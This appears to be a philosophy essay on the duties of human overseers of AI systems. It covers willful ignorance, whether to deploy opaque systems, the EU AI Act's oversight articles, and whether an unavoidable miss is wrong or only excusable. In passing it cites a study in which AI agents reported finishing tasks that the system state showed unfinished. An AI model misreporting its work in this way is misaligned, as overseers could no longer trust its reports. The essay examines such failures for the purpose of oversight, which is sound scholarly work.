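(1) A shirker avoids information because it has occurred to her that it might reveal a duty.

(2) Someone who has thought of this takes a moral risk by avoiding the information, unless they have honestly concluded that there is no such duty.

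(3) Taking such a risk is blameworthy.

(4) So shirking is blameworthy, even if the resulting ignorance would otherwise excuse what the shirker does later.

To support (2) and (3), Bruno describes people in Berlin who throw lit fireworks into subway entrances on New Year's Eve. Not knowing whether they will hurt anyone doesn't excuse them, because they know they might. A shirker also doesn't need to know which duty is at stake. Suppose a pill gives you two pleasant hours and then makes you break a promise, punch a stranger or shout a racist slur, each with a probability of one third. You ought to refuse it, even though you can't tell which wrong you would commit.

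The operator fits this description closely. She didn't know that the logs would point to 17 and 63, but she knew they might point to something. She also knew that two outputs would be harmful, so she cannot have honestly concluded that there was nothing to find. The regress does not help her either, because if she avoids learning whether moral risks matter, she must already suspect that they do. Bruno admits that someone who firmly believed there was nothing wrong with taking moral risks might escape blame, but he thinks such a person would be close to moral insanity.

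Bruno's account concerns blame and leaves open whether ignorance removes the duty or only excuses the breach. A prospectivist can identify the operator's duty. On the evening before the batch, her evidence showed that leaving the logs on was better than switching them off, so she had an evidence-relative duty to leave them on, and she could know that she had it.

People switch off logs for other reasons too. Tammy, another of Bruno's characters, skips the evening news to keep her mind clear before an exam and misses the report about the trainers. She isn't a shirker, because it never occurred to her that the news would matter morally. An operator who switches off the logs to save storage space, without thinking that they might reveal any harm, is like Tammy. A harder case is an operator who knows that the logs might reveal harm but switches them off because they expose customers' private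 messages to her staff. Bruno allows that she may be partly excused, depending on how reasonably she weighed the drawbacks. If exposing the messages would do more harm than keeping the logs would do good, she did nothing wrong.

According to Wieland's *Willful Ignorance* (2016), someone's ignorance is willful if the fact she ignores implies that she or someone else is acting wrongly, she should and could have considered it, and she didn't because knowing it would be inconvenient. One of his examples is the head of an investment bank who insists on not knowing how the bank makes its profits. An AI system's operator may find knowledge inconvenient because she wants to keep using the system, doesn't want to learn what it did last month, or wants to protect the colleague who built it.

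The successor doesn't meet these conditions, and he did no earlier wrong that could make him blameworthy now. But the odds are the same, so if he knows that two outputs in each batch are harmful and that each harmful output loses 100, he ought to block everything, as the operator ought to have done after flipping the switch. If he wonders why the system has no logs and decides not to ask, he becomes a shirker himself.

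### Setting the terms in advance

The operator's main wrong came before the batch, but the earlier decision to use the system may matter even more. Some systems have no useful logs to switch off, and when nobody can check a system's outputs, the person who decided to use it may have had the most important duty.

Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents. They call the person who delegates work to the agent the "principal". An example is the research-group lead whose agent handles her letters. Before the agent acts, the principal gives it what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of what the agent may do, the considerations it must respect, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. Their argument has three premises.

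(1) People who hold a role have a duty to guard against the harms that their activities in that role impose on others.

(2) The agenda sets out the reasons that the principal's role gives her, such as confidentiality or her commitment to her students.

(3) When the activity is running an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting, inspecting and revising the agenda.

(4) So a principal who does these things is thereby discharging her duty.

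Baum and colleagues stress that the principal has no further duty in that role, though the company that built the agent and the organisation that uses it have their own duties. She is still answerable for harm she could not have foreseen, but this is a separate claim about what happens afterwards.

Inspection matters because some harms show only in a pattern. Suppose that over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, and most turn out to be student requests for supervision. No single refusal would have looked wrong to an overseer, but the principal can see the pattern when she reads the week's record and can then change the agenda. An overseer who cannot recognise a harmful output in advance may still learn enough afterwards to prevent similar harm in the next batch.

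Premise (3) is the most open to doubt, because even an excellent agenda gives no protection if the agent ignores it. Baum and colleagues answer that the duty requires more than a show of oversight. The agent's behaviour must depend on the agenda, the principal must be able to compare what the agent did with what she asked, and her revisions must take effect in time. If a system cannot be made overseeable in this way, the duty "directs deferral rather than deployment". The duty therefore covers the decision whether to deploy as well as the oversight that follows.

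They suspect that current agents do not meet these conditions, citing a test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues. The test recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished a task when the system's state showed otherwise. They conclude that organisations should wait if high-risk agents need oversight in advance and these conditions cannot yet be met.

This answer makes (3) almost true by definition, because "genuine" oversight now includes whatever is needed to guard against the harm. But the duty to wait does not depend on (3). A driver whose windscreen is covered cannot guard against collisions while driving, but she still has a duty to guard against them, because she can leave the car parked. Similarly, an employer who cannot oversee a system can leave it switched off, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule out the duty to wait.

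In the batch case, the duty to wait is convincing when a harmful output loses 100. An overseer who can't check outputs must then block them all, which achieves no more than leaving the system off and adds the cost of running it. When a harmful output loses 20, running the system is worth 58 per batch, even though nobody can tell good outputs from bad. An employer who waited for a system she could oversee properly would lose that value. Baum and colleagues limit their conclusion to high-risk systems, so it need not apply to this one, but they do not say how much benefit would justify running a risk that nobody can inspect.

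### The default against opaque systems

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) start from the default that, other things being equal, people should not deploy an opaque system. Instead, people should do the work themselves or use a deterministic system, unless the opaque one clearly improves outcomes, streamlines the process or reduces the inputs needed.

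By "opaque" they mean that users, and perhaps developers, cannot see how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs. An overseer may still be able to recognise such a system's mistakes. In one of their examples, an opaque system that security staff use to flag possible threats flags an unarmed man. Someone reviews the footage, sees that he has no weapon, and nothing happens to him. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody able to stop the mistake. The default therefore seems most justified for opaque systems whose harmful outputs nobody can tell from the others in time.

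Their account of the exception relies on the idea that judgment is a limited resource, which fatigue and overload use up. A military commander can handle the threats she now faces but expects to start making bad decisions if the enemy opens another front. Her subordinates and superiors are equally stretched, and her deterministic systems cannot take enough of the load. She may then give an opaque system part of the work, such as intercepting incoming missiles, so that she can think about the rest. Wood and Rebera say she should first look for other ways to reduce the load. She also needs some understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make. If she has none, she ought not to deploy it, and if she has only a little, she should limit where, when and how it operates.

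As Wood and Rebera first state it, the exception is wide, because nearly anyone who buys an AI system expects it to streamline something. The default then mainly puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to deploy the system. The narrower exception, based on exhausted judgment, has a different problem, because a person whose judgment is running out is badly placed to assess how much she has left. Wood and Rebera acknowledge this and would bar people who lack the necessary self-knowledge from making such decisions. It would also help to decide in advance, while everyone is rested, which tasks a system may take over and when.

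### Opaque systems that do well

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are more willing to rely on such systems. They argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works. Patients and doctors trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they trusted the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding a system is also not enough to make people trust it. Suppose a simple, transparent program allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. People would trust it less if they learned how it works.

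On their proposal, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. This standard is evidence-relative because it refers to expected results. If a harmful letter loses its recipient 20, the system that writes refund letters could meet the standard, because every recipient can expect to gain even though nobody can identify the two harmful letters.

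An employer choosing a system has to consider whether the alternatives would be better, which their test leaves out. Suppose that clerks could write the same 100 letters at a cost of 0.2 each, including supervision. They would write four harmful letters, twice as many as the system, but a supervisor could recognise and stop some of them.

| Who writes the letters | Good letters sent | Harmful letters sent | Cost | Value if a harmful letter loses 20 |
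|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system, nothing checked | 98 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Clerks, no letters stopped | 96 | 4 | 20 | −4 |
| Clerks, three harmful letters stopped | 96 | 1 | 20 | 56 |
| Clerks, all four harmful letters stopped | 96 | 0 | 20 | 76 |

The system makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, but it is the better choice only if their supervisor misses at least one of the clerks' mistakes. Anyone who claims that an opaque system "outperforms humans" should therefore compare it with people whose work someone checks, not with people working alone. If a harmful letter causes a loss of 100, the opaque system should stay off, and the clerks are worth employing only if their supervisor catches every mistake.

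These totals may still leave out something owed to each recipient. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration, both epistemic and practical, towards the people they decide about. Using automated systems can violate these duties, which is a weighty reason against opaque ones. Suppose an employer refuses a customer a refund on the recommendation of a system that nobody understands. He cannot tell her whether it gave any weight to her illness, and telling her that the system is usually right does not answer her.

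Babic and colleagues would say that the customer has a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They compare this with an appeal court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what actually led to the decision. But they allow that a justification may rest on the process or on the overall distribution of results. They think it could be justifiable to distribute scarce vaccines at random in a medical emergency, though they regard a lottery for organ transplants as wrong in ordinary circumstances. A procedure can therefore sometimes meet their standard without considering anyone individually.

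The duty of consideration therefore seems to add to the case against deployment mainly when the system makes decisions about people that ought to depend on their circumstances. It has little force if the system forecasts the weather. Where the duty applies, an employer can know before deploying the system whether anyone will be able to say what it took into account.

### What Article 14 requires

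The EU AI Act turns part of this earlier duty into law. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and binds providers, the organisations that develop these systems and put them on the market. Baum and colleagues explain that Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. On this account, neither article gives the overseer herself a duty to block harmful outputs; that duty comes from her job.

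Under Article 14(4), the overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and "duly monitor its operation", so that she can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". She must also be able to interpret its output correctly, to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override it, and to stop it safely.

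These clauses concern what the overseer can understand, notice and do, and none of them requires anyone to stop every harmful output. The provider therefore has to put her in a good position to gather and use evidence. Whether she is in that position is a question of fact. If a provider had good evidence that overseers would notice dysfunctions, but they could not, then it did not enable them to do so, however reasonable its mistake. Read literally, the provider's duty is fact-relative, although what it must provide largely concerns the overseer's evidence.

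Other parts of the wording fit an evidence-relative reading better. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Risk is a matter of probability, so a court might judge the provider by what it should have expected rather than by what happened. "Duly" also suggests a standard of reasonable care. The text does not settle the philosophical dispute, and a court could read it either way. In practice the two readings will often agree, because a provider can plant errors to test whether overseers notice them, as Dong and colleagues did with the altered scores.

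In the batch case without a check, the overseer knows the system's limitations exactly and can stop it at any time, but she cannot tell which outputs are harmful. Whether this breaches Article 14 depends on whether "detecting" dysfunctions means spotting each one or noticing that the system produces them. For agents, Baum and colleagues read "unexpected performance" as a pattern across many actions. They leave open whether deploying an agent that fails their conditions would also breach Article 14, because what counts as commensurate oversight has to be decided case by case.

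These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, an employer deciding whether she may deploy a system that nobody can check has to rely mainly on moral argument and other laws.

### Whether known opacity is enough

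If Access is true, the overseer has no duty to block 17 and 63 in particular, but the employer may still have had a duty not to deploy the system.

(1) The employer can know that nobody will be able to tell which outputs are harmful.

(2) She can know roughly how often the system does harm and how serious the harm is.

(3) Someone who knows these things can work out whether running the system is better than not running it.

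(4) So the employer can know whether she ought to deploy it.

If the argument is sound, a duty not to deploy, like the duty to look, satisfies Access on every reading, and the employer can fulfil it by leaving the system off.

Opacity alone does not establish the duty not to deploy the system, however. Because nobody can pick out the harmful outputs, the decision depends on how frequent and how serious they are. If the harm is mild enough for the system to be worth running, the employer would need some other reason not to deploy it, such as a duty of consideration or the fact that strangers would bear the risk.

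The weak point in the argument is (2). Before anyone has used a system, its rate of harm may be unknown, and an audit can measure it only if someone can recognise the harm afterwards. The employer has a duty to find out the rate before deploying the system, for instance by running it on old cases whose results are known. If no such trial is possible, she has no probability to put into the calculation. Wood and Rebera's requirement of minimal understanding would then rule out deployment, as would a cautious rule that assumes the highest rate she cannot exclude.

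If a harmful output loses 100, the best physically possible course is to run the system and have the overseer block exactly 17 and 63, which yields 98. Objectivists who think the employer ought to take the first step of the best possible course must therefore say that she ought to deploy a system that she can predict will be useless or harmful. An objectivist can avoid this result by asking what the overseer would actually do after deployment instead of what she could do. The overseer would block everything or let harm through, so it is better to leave the system off. On this view, the employer's duty depends on how the overseer will act in her ignorance, although the overseer's own duty does not.

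The successor did not choose the system, but he decides each day whether to run it. Once he knows how often it does harm and that nobody can tell which outputs are harmful, he has the same reasons not to run it as an employer considering it for the first time. He is not to blame for the missing logs or for any batches he ran before he learned this. If he has no authority to shut the system down, he can still report the problem and block every output until someone acts on his report.

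## Whether an unavoidable miss is wrong or only excusable

Suppose the batch is the 100 refund letters, and each of the two harmful ones costs its recipient 20. Nobody can check the letters. Passing them all is worth 58, so on her evidence the overseer ought to pass them, and she does. Letter 17 gives a customer called Marta the wrong deadline, and she loses her refund. A prospectivist thinks the overseer did nothing wrong. An objectivist thinks she ought to have blocked letter 17 but should not be blamed for passing it. They agree about what happened, what she knew and that she is not to blame, which raises the question of what difference their disagreement makes.

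### Excuse and justification

The two verdicts correspond to two defenses. Baum and colleagues explain that someone who justifies her conduct denies that it was a fault, while someone who excuses it admits the fault but denies that she deserves blame. Their research-group lead could offer either defense when she discovers that her agent has been declining students' requests for supervision. She could say that the agent was right to rank those requests below more urgent commitments, or she could admit that her instructions should have set them apart but say that nobody could reasonably have expected her to see the gap.

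"I could not have known" can be a justification or an excuse. For a prospectivist it is a justification, because the overseer's ignorance means she had no duty to block letter 17. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, call ignorance in this role a "crypto-justification". They assume, without arguing for it, that obligations don't shift with a person's evidence.

Objectivists have to explain why "I could not have known" sounds like such a good defence if she did wrong. Sider suggests a principle, Access for blameworthiness, on which an act is blameworthy only if the person who did it could have known it would be blameworthy. Someone who accepts this principle but rejects Access can say that the defence removes the blame but leaves the duty in place. Sider thinks something like the principle is true, and that people who reject Access need it.

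Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, discusses a grandfather who gives his granddaughter peanut butter. Nobody has told him she is allergic, and he has no reason to suspect it. Montminy holds that giving it to her was wrong, but that the grandfather is blameless because he did not know it was wrong. A prospectivist agrees that he is blameless but thinks he did nothing wrong, so examples like this fit both views.

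The overseer's case is harder for objectivists. She could not have known that passing letter 17 was wrong, but she knew that her choice as a whole was wrong by objectivism's standard, as Jill does when she gives the safe drug. Access for blameworthiness doesn't imply that she is to blame, since she can know that an act is wrong without being to blame for it. But her excuse has to be that she didn't know which act was right and chose the least bad one she could identify, not that she didn't know she was doing wrong. In this she is like Graham's conscientious person, who accepts a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one.

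This looks more like a justification than an excuse. The grandfather will never give the girl peanut butter again, whereas the overseer will pass tomorrow's letters for the same reason she passed today's, and an objectivist would advise her to. The objectivist can answer that the overseer does wish she had blocked letter 17, but she is wishing she had known more, which doesn't suggest that she should have chosen differently with what she knew.

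### When ignorance fails to excuse

Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, describes a bookkeeper, Tamias, whose employer secretly traffics people. Tamias's ignorance excuses him if nothing in his work hints at this, but probably not if he notices suspicious entries in his spreadsheets and pushes the thought out of his mind. Miller gives two explanations of the difference. One is that people are to blame only for what others could reasonably have expected them to avoid. The other is that they are to blame for whatever shows a lack of concern for others. Both explanations excuse the overseer. Nobody could reasonably have expected her to pick out letter 17, and passing it shows no indifference to Marta, who stood to gain from the scheme as much as any other customer.

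The explanations can conflict when an overseer has all the facts. Suppose she reads letter 40 and sees that it hides a customer's right to appeal, but she was raised to think there is nothing wrong with misleading customers. Alvarez and Littlejohn hold that blameless ignorance of facts excuses people in a way that ignorance of moral truths does not. This overseer knows what makes the letter wrong, but it doesn't move her. They think it would be perverse if avoiding what one regards as immoral mattered more morally than avoiding what is immoral.

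They are arguing against Zimmerman, whose reasoning is roughly as follows.

(1) Someone who does wrong without believing it to be wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.

(2) She is to blame only for what she controls, directly or indirectly.

(3) She does not directly control whether she is ignorant.

(4) So she is to blame only if her ignorance results from something else that she did control.

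The same reasoning applies to whatever produced the ignorance, so all blame traces back to some act that the person believed to be wrong when she did it. Alvarez and Littlejohn reject the first premise, using an example that resembles the batch case. You write down ten tasks for the day. Your guardian angel tells you that nine of them are obligatory and one is forbidden, and offers to say which. You no longer believe of any particular task that you ought to do it, but you decline the offer and do all ten. You seem clearly to blame, although you didn't believe any particular task was wrong when you did it.

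Zimmerman could reply that you did believe the list as a whole contained a wrong. The example is still useful, because the overseer of the refund letters believed the same about her batch but seems blameless. You turned down a free way of finding the forbidden task, while she had no way of finding letter 17. If she had left a free check unused, she would be in your position.

Gideon Rosen defends Zimmerman's conclusion by arguing that it is unfair to blame a person for an act if he blamelessly believes that there is no compelling moral reason against it. Alvarez and Littlejohn compare this with the law. A court may refuse to excuse someone who knew the facts but not the law, and this is not obviously unfair, because it encourages people to find out what the law is. The comparison is weaker for people who never had a chance to learn better. Alvarez and Littlejohn say that if abuse or illness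 has destroyed someone's capacity for moral thinking, he needs no excuse, because he does not have the obligations. So they accept that some inability to know removes a duty, but they limit this to moral knowledge and to extreme cases.

### The complaint of the person harmed

An objectivist can say that the overseer wronged Marta. If the overseer owed it to her to block letter 17, passing it violated her right, just as the man in Graham's cloakroom violates the owner's right when he innocently takes the wrong jacket.

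Zimmerman, in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, extends his view to rights, so that ignorance affects people's rights as well as their duties. If rights correspond to duties, Marta has a right that the overseer block letter 17 only if the overseer has a duty to her to block it, and the overseer had no such duty on the evidence available to her. Marta's rights against the overseer therefore depend on what the overseer knows, which Marta may have no way of finding out.

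In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman tests his account of rights on promises and self-defence. Promises look like a problem for it, because if the company had promised every customer a correct letter, it would seem to have broken its promise to Marta, whatever its evidence was. A prospectivist could say that the company promised only to take reasonable care, but customers would not understand the promise that way. It would be better to treat the promise as a guarantee that obliges the company to put things right if a letter turns out to be wrong. Marta then has a claim against the company, although nobody did wrong by sending the letter.

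She may also have complaints that do not depend on letter 17 in particular, such as that nobody asked her whether she accepted the risk. Prospectivism draws attention to such complaints, sometimes with surprising results. Suppose each harmful letter had cost its recipient 100 and the overseer had still passed the batch. Each recipient would then have faced an expected loss of 1.02. If the overseer owed it to each of them not to impose that risk, she wronged all 100, including the 98 whose letters helped them. Objectivism implies that she wronged only the two who lost money. It seems odd that someone who received a helpful letter should have a complaint, though he might object if he learned what risk she had taken with him.

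Whether anyone owes Marta her money back is largely independent of whether the miss was wrong or only excusable. If you break a stranger's window to rescue a child from a fire next door, you do the right thing, but the stranger can still expect someone to pay for the glass. Both sides can therefore agree that Marta should get her refund. The company seems the more natural one to pay it, since it chose the system. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question that their account of responsibility does not settle.

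An apology is different, because people usually apologise for having done something wrong. An overseer who accepts objectivism can apologise to Marta for passing the letter. One who accepts prospectivism can say she is sorry about what happened, but if she apologised for passing the letter, she would be admitting to a wrong she doesn't think she committed.

### Whether a better-informed bystander may step in

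Suppose an engineer learns that letter 17 is harmful just as the overseer is about to pass it. He cannot reach her, but he can block the letter from his own computer. Objectivism and prospectivism both permit him to do so. According to objectivism, he would be preventing a wrong. According to prospectivism, he would be preventing her from doing what she ought to do, but he ought to block the letter because his duty depends on his own evidence.

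Prospectivists and objectivists disagree about the case in which the overseer resists the engineer. She sees an unknown user blocking letters, has good reason to think he is an intruder, and tries to lock him out. A prospectivist has to say that both are doing their duty, although each is trying to stop the other. An objectivist can say that the engineer acts rightly and that the overseer acts wrongly but is not to blame.

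This could matter if the engineer can stop the letter only by shutting down the overseer's computer, which would destroy an afternoon of her work. It seems easier to justify destroying the work of someone who is about to do wrong than that of someone who is doing her duty. Self-defence against an attacker who reasonably but mistakenly believes he is in the right raises the same problem. A prospectivist can still justify the engineer's action by comparing the lost work with the harm to Marta, and can add that the overseer would want him to act if she knew what he knows. This justification is plausible when her loss is small but gets weaker as the loss grows, whereas the objectivist can also appeal to the fact that she is about to violate Marta's right.

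### Whether there are only several "oughts"

One proposal is that the two sides do not really disagree, because the overseer ought to have blocked letter 17 in the fact-relative sense and ought to have passed it in the evidence-relative sense. This proposal works quite well after the event. People can use the fact-relative sense to say what went wrong for Marta, the evidence-relative sense to assess the choice, and the belief-relative sense to decide whether to blame the overseer.

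Zimmerman argues that attempts to reconcile the three views fail. Separating a fact-relative "ought" from an evidence-relative one is less helpful before the event, because the overseer, like Jill with her three drugs, can act on only one answer. If both are claims about what she ought to do overall, she cannot comply with both when they conflict. If only one is, objectivists and prospectivists still disagree about which.

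Someone can keep all three senses of "ought" but follow Parfit's advice to ignore the fact-relative one when deciding. They then agree with prospectivists about the question the overseer asks, and can still use the fact-relative sense to describe what would have been best. An objectivist will reject this, because objectivism is a claim about what the overseer was obligated to do, not only about which result would have been best. Zimmerman's reply therefore seems right about obligation, but it doesn't show that every later question about Marta has to use the same sense of "ought".

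### Answerability without fault

Another way to avoid the dispute is to ask what the overseer owes Marta whether or not she did wrong. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends a kind of responsibility called strict moral answerability. A person is morally answerable for something if others can sensibly ask her to give her reasons and justify herself. According to Kiener, two conditions are enough to make a person answerable for a harm.

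(1) She caused the harm.

(2) She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

This kind of answerability is strict because it doesn't require fault. Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver fulfilled his obligation to guard against collisions, but he still caused the child's death. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to ask him to acknowledge his part in it, explain what happened and assure them that he takes other people's safety seriously. A short answer may be enough, and sometimes he owes only an acknowledgement or an apology.

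This differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay compensation, or even be convicted, however careful she was. The driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he cannot refuse to answer for what happened.

Kiener's argument relies on John Gardner's claim that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, ought to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The driver took precautions against hitting anyone, but they failed. If he now dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect and so harm them again, which is why answering them is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

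The parents' claim is on the driver in particular, because only he can tell them what he was trying to do and how he regards what happened. A general duty to share information about how their child died wouldn't explain this, since a passer-by who saw the accident could also give them the facts.

David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity, because taking precautions against collisions is itself a response to the reasons against causing them. They conclude that the research-group lead is likewise answerable when her agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that no earlier case had suggested, even if her instructions were adequate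 and she reviewed its work carefully.

The overseer who passed letter 17 meets both conditions. Guarding against harmful letters is her job, and she can know this without knowing which letters are harmful. She also caused Marta's loss, at least in part, by passing the letter. Her causal role would be less clear if the system sent every letter she did not block, since philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent a harm causes it. Marta could also seek answers from other people. Kiener argues that harm caused by AI usually leaves many people answerable, such as the engineers who built a system and the people who tested it. Baum and colleagues add that each of them is fully answerable, so the overseer is no less answerable because the developer is too.

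Objectivists and prospectivists can both accept that the overseer is answerable, but they explain it differently. For an objectivist, the harm in letter 17 was a reason to block it, and because she did not act on that reason, she now has a reason to do the next best thing. On Kiesewetter's version of prospectivism, the harm was not yet a reason for her to block the letter, because she could not know about it. But she had a reason to guard against harmful letters in general, and once she learns of Marta's loss, that loss gives her a reason to help.

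Strict answerability removes much of the practical need to choose between the views. Marta gets an explanation, and perhaps an acknowledgement, without anyone having to decide whether the overseer did wrong. But the overseer still has to choose between telling her "I was right to pass your letter, and I am sorry that it harmed you" and "I ought to have blocked your letter, but I could not have known". By Baum and colleagues' own distinction, the first answer is a justification and the second is an excuse. The difference could have consequences if the overseer's employer keeps a record of breaches of duty, because the second answer admits to one.

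Neither answer can be as simple as the one Kiener suggests for the lorry driver, which is something like "I did my best, but I failed". The driver did not expect to hit anyone. The overseer knew that two of the letters would do harm, though it was only by chance that one of them went to Marta. She therefore has to explain why it was acceptable to run a scheme certain to harm two people. She can point out that every recipient, including Marta, could expect to gain from it, and that she had no better way of protecting them. If this is a good answer, she has reason to regret what happened to Marta but not to feel guilty about her choice. It would still be callous of her to treat the loss as none of her concern.

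### What overseers feel

People's feelings of responsibility may not match any of these verdicts. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those who could select only one action felt less responsible for the unavoidable crash than the others did. The difference between the groups was large (H = 98.87, p < 0.001, on a test that compares the ranking of answers across groups).

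The number of actions also affected how much participants thought they had caused the crash (H = 58.58, p < 0.001) and how much they thought they had known (H = 18.56, p < 0.001). Faas and colleagues measured knowledge with statements such as "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". Participants without a choice felt less knowledgeable, although everyone watched the same kind of video and had the same information about the drone. This may be partly reasonable, because the simulated AI system had left the correct action selectable in all of the first nine flights, so participants with only one action had good reason to expect it to work again. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility also differed between the groups (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), but ratings of its developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

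These results concern people's feelings, not their duties. A participant who agrees that she "was responsible" may mean that she caused the crash, that she ought to explain it, that she did wrong, or that she deserves blame. The dispute between objectivists and prospectivists depends on distinguishing these meanings. The questionnaire included separate questions about blame and punishment, but the article does not report the answers.

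If the company had given the overseer of the refund letters only one button to press, she might have felt that Marta's loss had little to do with her. But whether she owed Marta an answer would still depend on what she did and what her job required her to guard against.
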